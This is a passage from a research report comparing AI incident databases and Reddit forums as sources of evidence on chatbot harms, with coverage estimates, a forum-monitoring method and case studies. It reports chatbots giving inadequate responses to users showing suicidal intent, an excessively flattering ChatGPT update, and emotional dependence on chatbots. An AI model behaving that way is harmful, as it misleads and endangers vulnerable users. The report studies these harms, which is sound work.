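| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases after removing general stories and duplicates | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Only six of AIID's 12 entries for 2025 are about particular people. Three are safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give bad responses, which AIID's current rules would probably classify as "issues" rather than incidents. The other three are general stories: a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI, a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a review of chatbot characters designed to promote harm.

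AIM has far more repetition. Its software adds articles to an event for only four days, so a report of a lawsuit or a long feature published months later is likely to become a separate entry. Most of the 77 entries were about self-harm and the lawsuits that followed, or about chatbots' behaviour in general. AIM has about six times as many incidents as AIID, but the search found only half as many individual cases in it. The two searches differed, but the comparison is still a good reason not to judge a database's coverage by its size.

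The estimate of 4 million starts from the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. The researchers then made three calculations:

1. They took the 18% of users who are in the US and divided by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic, which fell from about 75% to about 60%. This gives 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
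2. They multiplied by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations explicitly indicate possible suicidal plans or intent.
3. They multiplied by the share of inadequate responses, based on OpenAI's tests of successive models: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

Recalculating the paper's figures gives results close to the published totals. Assuming steady growth, there were on average roughly 54 million weekly US users in 2024. Taking 0.15% of them for 52 weeks gives 4.2 million conversations, and 60% of those is 2.5 million. The same method, applied month by month, gives about 12.5 million conversations for 2025, of which 4.2 million had an inadequate response. The paper prints one division as 3 ÷ 1.7 instead of 1.7 ÷ 3, but its conclusion that the rate of harm fell to a little over half its earlier level is correct.

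The estimate depends on several uncertain assumptions. It treats every chatbot like ChatGPT, which is especially doubtful for Character.AI, a service popular with teenagers and designed to be agreeable. It also applies an October 2025 figure for suicidal conversations to the previous 21 months, counts one conversation per affected user per week, and assumes that people used OpenAI's default model. OpenAI's difficult test conversations probably inflate the estimate, but the 0.15% covers only explicit signs of suicidal plans or intent, so it misses some people who seek support over self-harm.

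On these assumptions, inadequate responses fell from about 650,000 in July 2025 to 240,000 in August, a drop that the yearly totals don't show. Nearly four-fifths of the year's total came before August. The drop appears because the researchers applied the improvement in OpenAI's new model to every other company's chatbot at the same moment, though nobody observed such a drop across all chatbots.

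Dividing 12 by 4 million doesn't measure AIID's coverage, because the two figures count different things. Most of the individual cases in the databases involve a death or injury, or a lawsuit over one, that became news, while the estimate counts inadequate responses regardless of what happened to the user afterwards. AIID could include most of the deaths that families publicly blame on chatbots and still include almost none of the conversations in the estimate. Measuring its coverage of deaths would require a full count of deaths in which a chatbot played a part, which doesn't exist.

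Mengesha and colleagues suggest using database entries as a minimum for the true amount of harm, because so many harms go unreported. This works for individual cases that someone has checked, but it works badly for general stories. Their language model estimated that the 12 entries for 2025 represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, an elevenfold range that is too wide to give a useful minimum. Nearly all of these cases came from two of the general stories.

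### Which harms are missing?

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Most of these incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system, such as the targets of deepfakes. Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 incidents.

The researchers point out that AIID and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be "sudden". Harm that builds up over time, such as addiction, isolation or a loss of critical thinking, is therefore unlikely to appear in these databases, and it may fall mainly on users. Sensational subjects that the public already understands, such as deepfakes, may be overreported. People who secretly use AI at work or university also have a reason to keep quiet when something goes wrong.

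The same imbalance appears in records about children. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 child-related incidents, with 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. About a third (447) involved sexualised images or sexual exploitation, while 79 involved addiction or compulsive use and 36 involved emotional distress. The researchers warn that these numbers show what gets reported, not which harms are most common. Parents and police can identify an event such as a fake nude image circulating around a school, but they usually can't identify a child's growing dependence on a chatbot in the same way.

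None of the 1,331 incidents includes a child's own account. Every description comes from someone else, such as a journalist, a regulator, a company or a party to a lawsuit. These sources may describe the event accurately without knowing what the child thought the chatbot was or why the child kept returning to it.

The sources for these incidents are also mostly in English. Jiao and colleagues did not record where the incidents happened, so their data cannot show how large the gap is for any country. AIM chooses articles to summarise by each outlet's rank in its home country, which may help a little, but it cannot summarise a harm that no outlet reported.

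Companies could fill some of these gaps, since they hold the conversations and usage data, but few are legally required to report incidents publicly. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%). The comparison did not include private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any of the companies studied except Alphabet.

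Changes in coverage over time are also hard to interpret. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. The share for a theme such as privacy can fall because companies have solved a problem, because journalists are tired of it, or because another subject has produced more news.

### What the databases do well

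Readers can check the sources behind a database entry, which is often impossible with an anonymous post. Each AIID incident links to its sources, and editors try to keep the full text of those sources in case a page disappears. Richards and colleagues found 4,743 reports for 962 incidents in March 2025, an average of about five per incident and a maximum of 58. Several reports can still repeat the same mistake, but readers can compare them and see who made each claim.

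AIID's basic definition of an incident has also stayed the same. The editors' 2024 paper and 2026 guide both define it as an alleged harm or near harm, in which an AI system played a part, to people, property or the environment. The detailed rules have changed, but they are public, so a researcher can work out which entries a change affects. AIID also publishes copies of the whole database, so other researchers can repeat a count on the same data.

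Incident databases keep old entries, and editors can add a court ruling or a company's response, or correct the description if new evidence appears. If editors merge two entries, the old number redirects to the surviving entry. Someone investigating a new chatbot harm can therefore look for earlier cases and find out what happened afterward.

News reports and legal documents also provide context. Those about the boy who died describe a relationship that developed over months, which allowed Jiao and colleagues to identify two weaknesses in the product: it did not direct him to crisis support, and it offered emotionally intimate conversations to a minor. But these sources seldom contain enough technical detail for an engineer to find a fault. Richards and colleagues think the reports are more useful for studying how companies, lawmakers and the public respond to a harm.

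## Which harms and which people do forums add, and which do they leave out?

Forums can record harms that are too small or too slow to become news, because people can post on Reddit without first persuading a reporter or an editor. Incident databases mostly miss these harms. But a harm appears on a forum only if someone notices it and is willing to describe it to strangers, and many people now ask a chatbot instead.

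### Small faults and slow harms

Minor faults that affect many people are easy to find on a forum. In a three-year study of r/ChatGPT, Dai and colleagues found 370 posts about lost, deleted or missing conversations from the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Some of these users may have lost nothing, since part of the discussion was about the sidebar that lists old chats. A newspaper is unlikely to report that one person's chat history has disappeared, but 370 posts in a week give OpenAI a good reason to check whether it deleted anything.

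Forums can also show that a privacy setting confuses people. If the setting works as the company intended, a database has no event to record, and the only sign of trouble may be many people asking the same question. On r/ChatGPT, privacy concerns became more common over the three years as users told ChatGPT more about themselves. These concerns appeared in 1.6% of all posts but in 3.5% of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy. People who confide in ChatGPT may especially need a clear explanation of what happens to their conversations.

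Journalists usually hear of emotional dependence only after a death or a lawsuit. On r/ChatGPT, Dai and colleagues found 2,253 posts about therapy (by 2,052 users) and 2,926 about attachment or companionship (by 2,665 users). Both subjects became more common after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers composed examples based on real posts to protect users' privacy. In one, the writer asks whether chatting with an AI boyfriend counts as emotional cheating, because their fiancé has seen some of the chats and is very upset.

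A fifth of the posts about therapy also included a personal story about ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts, so the number of therapy posts is not a count of harms. The posts are still a better starting point for studying dependence than the news, which covers only a few extreme cases.

### Harms that people do not post about

Only 0.4% of the posts about companionship mentioned privacy, less than a third of the overall rate, although people who treat a chatbot as a partner probably tell it very private things. People who aren't worried about a harm are unlikely to look for signs of it, so these users might be among the last to notice if a company misused their conversations.

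Shame could push people towards forums or away from them. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, describe two views. One is that people join support communities for recognition from other people, which a chatbot cannot replace. The other is that people find it easier to confide in a machine that doesn't judge them, so the most personal communities should lose posts first. They concluded that the data from around ChatGPT's launch cannot yet show which view is right. If the second is, someone who is ashamed of depending on a chatbot may tell only the chatbot.

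Other victims post about the harm without mentioning a chatbot. Someone who misses a tax deadline after bad advice from a chatbot may ask how to appeal without saying where the advice came from. A person who has become isolated may describe the loneliness without connecting it to months of late-night chats with a chatbot. A researcher who searches for chatbot names will find neither post.

Some victims, such as the targets of deepfakes, have never used the chatbot. They have little reason to visit a subreddit for ChatGPT users, so news reports are probably the better source of information about these harms.

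### Who posts on r/ChatGPT, and why

Between 1 December 2022 and 30 November 2025, 89,346 users wrote the 137,154 posts in Dai and colleagues' study. The median user posted once, and only 32 users posted more than 50 times. About half of each day's posts came from people who had not posted there before. A sudden cluster of complaints on r/ChatGPT is therefore likely to come from many different people. This is less likely for a run of submissions to AIID, which has a few very active contributors. But because most r/ChatGPT users post only once, an investigator who wants to know how someone's dependence developed over six months will rarely find earlier posts by the same person.

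At the end of 2025, ChatGPT had roughly 9,500 weekly users for every person who had posted on the subreddit in the three years. The number of posts did not grow with the number of subscribers, so the share of experiences that people described there almost certainly shrank as ChatGPT spread.

Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, white and educated, according to earlier research that Dai and colleagues cite. A problem that mainly affected older people, for example, might hardly appear on the subreddit.

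Dai and colleagues also filtered out deleted posts, posts of fewer than ten words and posts with fewer than two comments. These rules are a reasonable way to exclude spam, but they would exclude the first report of a new harm if nobody replied to it.

People tend to post about what feels new or upsetting, so the subjects of their posts change as a product becomes familiar. In January 2023, 61% of the requests for help on r/ChatGPT asked how to use ChatGPT or asked for guidance. By November 2025, this had fallen to 26%, while the share saying that ChatGPT was not working as expected had risen from 17% to 32%. The increase is poor evidence that ChatGPT had become less reliable, because users had learned what to expect and were more likely to post when they didn't get it.

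Strong feelings affected posting even more clearly when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many users were attached to, with GPT-5. In the week after the release, r/ChatGPT had 4,898 posts, several times the usual number. Of these, 1,332 complained about the product version, the removal of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 406 of the complaints (30.5%) involved emotional engagement. Of those, 164 were about therapy or companionship, and the other 242 showed emotional engagement in other ways, such as grief over a lost conversation. Yet according to an industry study that Dai and colleagues cite, less than 2% of ChatGPT messages are about companionship or other social or emotional matters.

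Dai and colleagues consider this gap some evidence of how strongly ChatGPT affects these users. The gap could also exist because attached users are more willing to post. The release also took away something they particularly valued, so that week may not have been typical. A company that looked only at its message counts could easily have underestimated the problem, but the 30.5% does not measure how many users were distressed.

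### Do people still ask each other?

On Stack Overflow, people have almost stopped asking questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these totals:

| Period | New questions on Stack Overflow |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Stack Overflow received 969 new questions in September 2026, compared with about 207,000 in March 2014, its busiest month, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). KIberblick and PPC Land both used Stack Exchange's public database, but the count for a given month depends on when someone looks it up. PPC Land found 1,076 questions for June 2026 and 1,442 for July, while KIberblick later found 1,705 and 1,175. Deleted questions disappear from the database, which could explain why the July count fell,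 but not why the June count rose. All four counts are less than 1% of the peak.

Chatbots are probably a large part of the explanation, though not all of it. The number of questions per month had already fallen by almost half between the peak and ChatGPT's launch, and many programmers blame strict moderation and a harsh tone towards beginners. Three findings suggest that chatbots made the decline much faster:

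- Basic questions, which a chatbot can answer most easily, fell from about 33% of the total before generative AI to 6.7% three years later, according to *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026).
- The site's askers began posting fewer questions each as soon as ChatGPT came out, while people who mainly answered questions kept asking at the same rate. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) reports this difference.
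- In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions, and 70% said they looked for answers by asking AI. Another 16% visited more often to check what an AI had told them.

A smaller site in the same network shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of chatbots. Ethereum Stack Exchange, where developers ask about the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, received 8,316 questions in 2022 and 873 in 2025. But the cryptocurrency market slumped in 2022 and 2023, and questions had fallen by 64% during an earlier slump, before ChatGPT existed. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) describes the later questions as a filtered sample, because each one is a need that an AI assistant did not meet. Questions can therefore fall even if people have as many problems as before.

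Stack Overflow's head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that critics who predict the site's demise confuse "a change in how people access knowledge" with the loss of that knowledge. This is a fair point about old programming answers, which chatbots can still draw on, but it is less reassuring for early warning, which depends on new questions.

Reddit has not had the same collapse. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 communities where people ask for practical advice, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting, where a chatbot is a poor substitute for other members. In the six months after ChatGPT's launch, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, compared with the same months a year earlier. The margin of error rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. Posts in support communities, such as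 r/GriefSupport and r/SuicideWatch, showed no clear change either.

An earlier study found a fall of about 8% in Reddit advice communities, but it compared them only with the same communities a year earlier. To see how misleading such comparisons could be, Ibrahim and Zaki repeated their own analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Some kinds of community were already growing or shrinking by similar amounts. For example, communities for casual curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, had 18% fewer posts after ChatGPT's launch, but they had already been losing about 18% a year.

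Six months may have been too soon for people to change their habits, but by 2024 and 2025, posts in the advice communities had risen by 24% relative to the hobby communities. The researchers do not attribute the increase to ChatGPT, because Google changed how it presented Reddit's content in the same period. AI-written posts do not seem to be hiding a large decline in human ones, since their estimated share rose by only two or three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby communities.

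These findings do not cover r/ChatGPT because the researchers included only communities founded by the end of 2017. People still ask strangers on Reddit about law and computers, but it is unknown whether they are as willing as before to ask about a chatbot's behaviour.

Reddit may also be about to lose visitors. In late November 2026, *Reddit Continues To Decline* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google Search was sending Reddit fewer people. *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) reports that Reddit's management has said daily users could fall by a low double-digit percentage. This could matter for early warning because many posts on r/ChatGPT come from first-time posters, some of whom presumably find the subreddit through search.

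Much less is known about Quora, which has no public query tool like Stack Exchange's. *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes Quora as becoming a platform that brings AI services together, but gives no count of its questions.

### What people ask the chatbot instead

A person who asks a chatbot about a worry leaves no public post. Kim, Wu and colleagues looked for such questions in WildChat, a collection of 3.2 million conversations between people and chatbots (*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, 2026). They used language models to search 1.7 million English prompts and found 14,727 about digital security or privacy, a little under 1%. Many were technical, including 4,847 about network and system security. Another 2,239 were about data privacy and ethics, and 336 were about online harassment and safety.

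The researchers then read 450 of the prompts, taking 50 from each of nine categories. Some users asked whether a shopping app or a website was safe, and others wanted help appealing a ban from an online service. In 46 prompts, about a tenth of the sample, users asked about the chatbot itself. One asked whether it was possible to use ChatGPT to follow someone and analyse their private life, and another asked the chatbot whether it knew that it was recording their conversations. That share may not hold for all security and privacy questions, because the sample did not reflect how common each category was.

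On a forum, other users could have answered these questions from their own experience, and a researcher could have noticed if the same worry kept coming up. In private chats, usually only the chatbot's company can notice such a pattern.

WildChat cannot show how many of these people would otherwise have asked on a forum. Its users reached the chatbots through Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers, so they probably know more about technology than most people. But chatbots now answer such questions well enough that many users have little reason to ask anyone else. Kim and colleagues gave 270 requests for security and privacy advice to GPT-5.5, and for 98% of the requests, its answers had an average score of at least 7 out of 10.

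### Who can study the posts?

Outsiders can use forum posts as a warning only if they can search them. Stack Exchange lets anyone search its questions, except deleted ones. Searching Reddit is more complicated. For the r/ChatGPT study, Dai and colleagues combined data from Reddit's programming interface (API) with data from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts. Ibrahim and Zaki used Arctic Shift, a successor to Pushshift.

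Changes to data access can disrupt a forum as well as the research on it. In the summer of 2023, many Reddit communities restricted posting in protest at new API prices. Anyone monitoring those communities would have seen fewer posts for reasons unrelated to harm.

Reddit has a commercial reason to control its data. It agreed a licensing deal with Google in February 2024, and PPC Land notes that it sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly training on its content without permission. *Reddit Is Going Logged-In Only* (Csutoras, 2026) describes tests that require people to log in. A regulator or reporter could still open an account, but a login requirement could make it harder for independent archives to collect posts.

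Researchers also have ethical reasons to limit what they collect. Ibrahim and Zaki did not record usernames, because their sample included communities for abuse survivors and people in crisis. This protects the people who post, but it means researchers cannot check whether two reports of a harm come from the same person or ask the people who posted them for details.

### Estimating how many harms both sources miss

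Capture-recapture, the method of estimating a total from two overlapping lists, could show how much forums and databases miss between them. The formula is:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of harms on the two lists, and m is the number on both.

Suppose researchers find 200 harms on forums and 50 in a database, with 10 on both lists. The forums include 10 of the database's 50 harms, or 20%. If they also include 20% of all harms, the total is 200 × 50 ÷ 10 = 1,000. The two lists contain 240 different harms, so about 760 would be on neither.

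When journalists find their stories on forums, the error can be large. Suppose the true total is 1,000, as estimated, and journalists then report another 20 harms they found on forums. The database now has 70 harms, and 30 of them are also on the forums' list. The estimate falls to 200 × 70 ÷ 30, or about 467, although the true total is still 1,000.

The estimate can also be too high, because the two sources tend to record different harms. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 harms are slow, such as dependence, and 500 are sudden, such as data leaks. The forums record 160 slow harms and 40 sudden ones, while the database records 50 sudden harms and no slow ones. Since the database has a tenth of the sudden harms, it should include about four of the forums' 40. The estimate is then 200 × 50 ÷ 4 = 2,500.

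Researchers can partly correct this by treating each kind of harm separately. For the sudden harms, this gives the correct total, 40 × 50 ÷ 4 = 500. They can't estimate the total for the slow harms, because the database contains none to compare with the forums' 160. The method also can't count harms that nobody notices, since these can't appear on either list.

Matching the lists would also be difficult, because a forum user and a journalist may describe the same harm with different details, and the user is often anonymous. In the first example, missing three of the ten matches would raise the estimate from 1,000 to about 1,430.

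No published study appears to have measured the overlap between forums and incident databases for chatbot harms. Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap among AIID, AIAAIC and AIM would give too low a figure, because these databases often rely on the same news stories. A first study comparing forums with databases could focus on one sudden kind of harm, such as chatbots showing users other people's conversations. Posts and news reports about such a fault usually name the chatbot and give a date, so they would be easier to match.

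## Do forums show a harm sooner than news and databases do?

Forums can show a harm first, but there is little evidence about how often they do. The most detailed evidence comes from r/ChatGPT. A program processing its posts in date order would have detected people's growing emotional reliance on ChatGPT in October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. But a newspaper had already written about chatbots as therapists by that month. A forum was clearly first in only one of three well-documented cases of chatbot harm, and in that case OpenAI took ChatGPT offline the same day.

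### The rise in posts about therapy and attachment

Dai and colleagues wanted to find effects of ChatGPT that nobody had thought to look for, so they let software find the subjects of the posts:

1. A language model turned each post into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. Posts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a type of small neural network, learned to reconstruct these lists from 128 building blocks called features, using only four for each post. This limit encourages each feature to represent something that many posts have in common.
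3. Another language model described each feature in words, such as "login problems".
4. The same model checked the posts against each description three times, and the majority answer became the label.

The researchers set aside 42 features that were too general, too rare, or about images or product releases, which left 86, including therapy and attachment. The share of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. The therapy feature also appeared under two other ways of grouping the posts, so it is probably not a quirk of the software.

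To date the start of each rise, the researchers fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases. Both lines bent upward on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. This date is imprecise because the neighbouring releases on the list were in January and July, so the method could easily have assigned a rise that began in April or June to May. In April, OpenAI had also started giving ChatGPT a memory of past conversations. The researchers do not claim to have proved that GPT-4o caused the rise.

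### Watching the posts day by day

People studying three years of posts at once can see a trend that nobody could have recognised at the time. Dai and colleagues therefore designed a second method, PuLSE, which uses only the posts available up to each date. It starts with 64 features learned from the first 16 weeks of r/ChatGPT posts and runs two kinds of test.

The first test checks whether the features still describe new posts well. If they don't, the program learns a new set from all the posts so far, as it did in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. The second test follows a feature that a person has chosen, and raises an alert if there is strong evidence that the feature's share of posts is more than 5% above its past average. For a feature that averaged 2% of posts in the past, the threshold would be 2.1%.

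In the second test, the program starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets each day that the feature's share will be above the threshold. If the true share is at or below the threshold, the money does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching ten units is at most 10%. Reaching ten units therefore counts as 10-to-1 evidence that the share has risen above the threshold.

An ordinary statistical test is unsuitable because it is designed for a single check. Anyone who repeats it every day will eventually get a false alarm by chance. With the betting test, the 10% limit covers the whole monitoring period, however long it lasts. If the program watches several features, it splits the 10% equally among them. With three features, each needs evidence of 30 to 1, and with 64, each needs 640 to 1.

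The guarantee limits the chance of an alert when a feature's share has not risen. It does not mean that 90% of alerts are correct, because that also depends on how many features really rise. It also does not limit how many real increases the test misses. A news story that prompts more posts about therapy could also cause a statistically correct alert.

### How quickly can a test like this work?

Suppose the threshold is 2.1%, r/ChatGPT receives 107 posts a day (its median over the three years), and the true share of therapy posts has risen to 4%. The best bet for detecting this rise changes the evidence after every post:

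- after a therapy post, multiply it by 4 ÷ 2.1 = 1.905
- after any other post, multiply it by 96 ÷ 97.9 = 0.981

If the share of therapy posts were still 2.1%, the average multiplier per post would be 0.021 × 1.905 + 0.979 × 0.981, which is 1, so the evidence would not grow on average. At 4%, a typical day has about four therapy posts and 103 others, and the evidence roughly doubles each day. It reaches 2.1 after one day, 4.4 after two and 9.3 after three, and passes 10 after about 330 posts.

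A rise to 2.5% is much harder to detect, because even with the best multipliers, 1.190 and 0.996, the evidence grows by only about 4% a day.

| Features watched | Evidence needed | If the share rises to 4% | If the share rises to 2.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 330 posts (3 days) | 6,300 posts (2 months) |
| 3 | 30 to 1 | 490 posts (5 days) | 9,300 posts (3 months) |
| 64 | 640 to 1 | 930 posts (9 days) | 17,600 posts (5½ months) |

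These times are optimistic because nobody knows the size of a rise in advance. The published test adjusts its bets as it goes and is far more cautious. It uses one average per day and caps the bet, so the evidence can grow each day by at most the gap between that day's share and the threshold. With a share of 4%, the evidence would grow by at most 1.9% a day and take about four months to reach 10 to 1, instead of three days. The test's caution may therefore explain part of the delay between GPT-4o's release in May and the alert in October.

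### Who already knew?

The alert came from a feature that Dai and colleagues describe as emotional reliance on AI as a therapist or confidant. The program would have raised the alert on 20 October 2024 if it had monitored only that feature, on 29 October with three features, and on 17 December with all 64. The researchers use 29 October as their main result.

The paper's appendix lists what OpenAI and journalists had said publicly by various dates. How early the alert was depends on which of these statements one compares it with.

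| Event | Date | Alert of 29 October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI discusses emotional reliance in its safety report on GPT-4o | August 2024 | About two months later or more |
| The Washington Post covers AI therapy | 25 October 2024 | Four days later |
| OpenAI publishes an experiment on users' emotional responses | March 2025 | Four to five months earlier |
| OpenAI withdraws the flattering update | 29 April 2025 | Six months earlier |
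| Rolling Stone reports on delusions linked to ChatGPT | May 2025 | At least six months earlier |

OpenAI may have known more than it published. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "closely tracking" such use "for the past year or so". If so, OpenAI would have learned little from the alert, though it could still have helped people outside the company. Dai and colleagues write that most news coverage in late 2024 relied on personal stories, and that little was known about how many people used ChatGPT in this way. The alert would have added evidence that the subject was becoming more common on r/ChatGPT.

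The six-month lead over the April withdrawal is the least useful comparison, because the withdrawn update introduced a new fault that posts from October could not have predicted. An increase in therapy posts also isn't a harm in itself, so someone who received the alert would still have had to read the posts to find out whether anyone was worse off.

### How convincing is the October alert?

Dai and colleagues already knew that emotional reliance had become a public concern when they ran the program on old posts. They also chose the therapy feature by hand. An analyst in 2024 might have watched something else, such as privacy complaints or medical advice.

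The result also depended on which set of features the program was using. The earliest set, from March 2023, included a therapy feature that never raised an alert, even when the program watched nothing else. The closest feature in the September 2023 set was medical and psychological advice. A test that began in September would have raised an alert on 19 December 2024 if the program had watched only this feature. If it had watched all 64 features, the alert would not have come until 30 May 2025, a month after OpenAI withdrew the update. The October alert was possible because the program happened to learn a better set in April 2024, shortly before GPT-4o came out.

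The program's therapy category also seems to have been very broad. Between 20 October and 17 December, the evidence grew from 10:1 to 640:1. If the researchers ran the test exactly as published, the feature's share must have averaged at least seven percentage points above the threshold during those weeks. But even in November 2025, the language model labelled only 3% of posts as being about therapy, so many of the posts behind the alert were probably only loosely related to therapy.

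It is also unclear how many other alerts an analyst would have received. The researchers published alert dates for five features from the two middle sets, including gratitude towards ChatGPT and spirituality, and all five raised alerts by the end of May 2025. Gratitude raised one as early as 25 October 2024 when watched alone, and the researchers doubt that anyone would have considered it important at the time. They did not report how many of the remaining features would have raised alerts, so readers cannot tell whether the therapy alert would have stood out or been one of dozens.

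A smaller problem is that GPT-4.1-mini, the language model that described the features, did not exist in October 2024. An older model could presumably have described them, perhaps less well. The researchers now run a website that they update daily with new posts. If it raises alerts before anyone knows which subjects will matter, those alerts will be much better evidence than the October 2024 alert.

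### March 2023: other people's chat titles

The bug that showed ChatGPT users the titles of strangers' conversations is the clearest example of a forum being first. According to MobileSyrup (2023), a Reddit user reported it first, posting a photo of titles they did not recognise. ITPro's *ChatGPT privacy flaw exposes users’ chatbot interactions* dates the first reports on Reddit and Twitter to 20 March, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline that day. News reports followed within the week, and some, such as the BBC's *ChatGPT bug leaked users' conversation histories*, described the images users had shared on the two sites.

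The posts revealed only part of the problem. OpenAI found a more serious exposure in its own investigation. In a statement on 24 March, reproduced in SlashGear's *Why Privacy Fears Took ChatGPT Offline This Week* (2023), it said that 1.2% of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, might have had personal data revealed to another user. The data included names, email addresses, payment addresses and the last four digits of credit card numbers, according to Mashable's *The ChatGPT bug exposed more private data than previously thought, OpenAI confirms* (2023). The exposure lasted from 1 a.m. to 10 a.m. Pacific time. Few people were likely to notice it, because another user would have had to open a subscription email or a payment page to see the data.

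The forum was at most a few days ahead of the news and at most a few hours ahead of OpenAI's response. None of these reports establishes whether OpenAI learned of the bug from Reddit. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 516* dates the incident to 20 March but doesn't show when editors created the entry.

### July 2025: shared conversations in search results

ChatGPT users could create a public link to a conversation and choose to let search engines find it. An editor's note in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1186* (2025) says that the Internet Archive had saved many of these conversations by June 2024, but that reporting on the problem began only around the end of July 2025. Cox (2025), in *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*, dates a *Fast Company* article about it to 30 July. Neither source mentions an earlier forum post.

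Users had little reason to notice the problem. They had chosen the option themselves, and it came with a disclaimer, as Fortune (2025) reported. A user who missed or misunderstood the disclaimer would have discovered it only by searching for their own conversation.

OpenAI acted quickly once journalists had found the conversations. Morris (2025), in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*, reported on 5 August that the company had removed the option. Editors created the AIID entry on 25 August, 26 days after the Fast Company article. AIM's entry, the OECD's *OpenAI Removes ChatGPT Sharing Feature After Private Conversations Indexed by Google* (2025), is dated 30 July, but it also describes the public outcry and OpenAI's response, so the software probably wrote or updated the text later. The date on an AIM entry is therefore a poor guide to when the entry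 became available.

A database entry that is late in recording one harm can still give early warning of another. The AIID entry listed Claude among the chatbots whose shared conversations were publicly accessible. Eleven months later, in July 2026, the OECD's *Claude AI Shared Chats Expose Sensitive Data via Google Search* (2026) recorded that Google searches were returning Claude conversations containing passwords for software services and details of cryptocurrency wallets.

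### How much did the shared conversations reveal?

In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues measured how much private information people had exposed through shared links. In August 2025 they used search engines and web archives to collect conversations with three chatbots. They kept only the users' side of each conversation and replaced obvious identifiers, such as email addresses, with placeholders. They then used a language model running on their own computer to look for 44 kinds of private information.

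| Chatbot | Conversations analysed | Conversations with private information | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 87,035 | 6,135 | 7.0% |
| Gemini | 10,736 | 1,051 | 9.8% |
| Copilot | 2,571 | 945 | 36.8% |
| Total | 100,342 | 8,131 | 8.1% |

Copilot's high figure could come from the tasks people use it for, or from how its conversations reached search engines and archives, so it does not show that Copilot protects data worse than the others.

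The model found 9,623 disclosures in these conversations and rated 76% of them as low risk. It rated 1,984 as high risk and 247 as critical, which covers disclosures such as passwords and identifiable health records. Long conversations were riskier. Among the 2,036 that the researchers had to split into parts for the model, 20% contained private information, and 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation. People may have forgotten what they typed by the time they share a long conversation, and a quick look at the beginning would often miss the private part.

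Three privacy experts checked 200 of the conversations. The model had flagged 83 of these, and a majority of the experts agreed with it on 69. They also found private information in 31 of the 117 conversations it had not flagged. If those 117 were typical, the model missed about 24,000 conversations in the whole collection, and the true share would be about 31% instead of 8%. The sample may not have been typical, but Mollaeefar and colleagues also regard 8% as a minimum. The model overcounted one common category, location data, which it found in 24 of the 200 conversations, about twice as many as the experts did on average.

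The researchers did this work after the news broke, so it was not an early warning. But many of the conversations had been in a public archive since at least June 2024. Anyone who searched the archive then could have found the problem a year earlier, without waiting for a user to complain.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

In 2024 a 60-year-old man spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. He had wanted to cut table salt (sodium chloride) out of his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced it with sodium bromide for about three months. Eichenberger and colleagues reported the case in a medical journal the following year (*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

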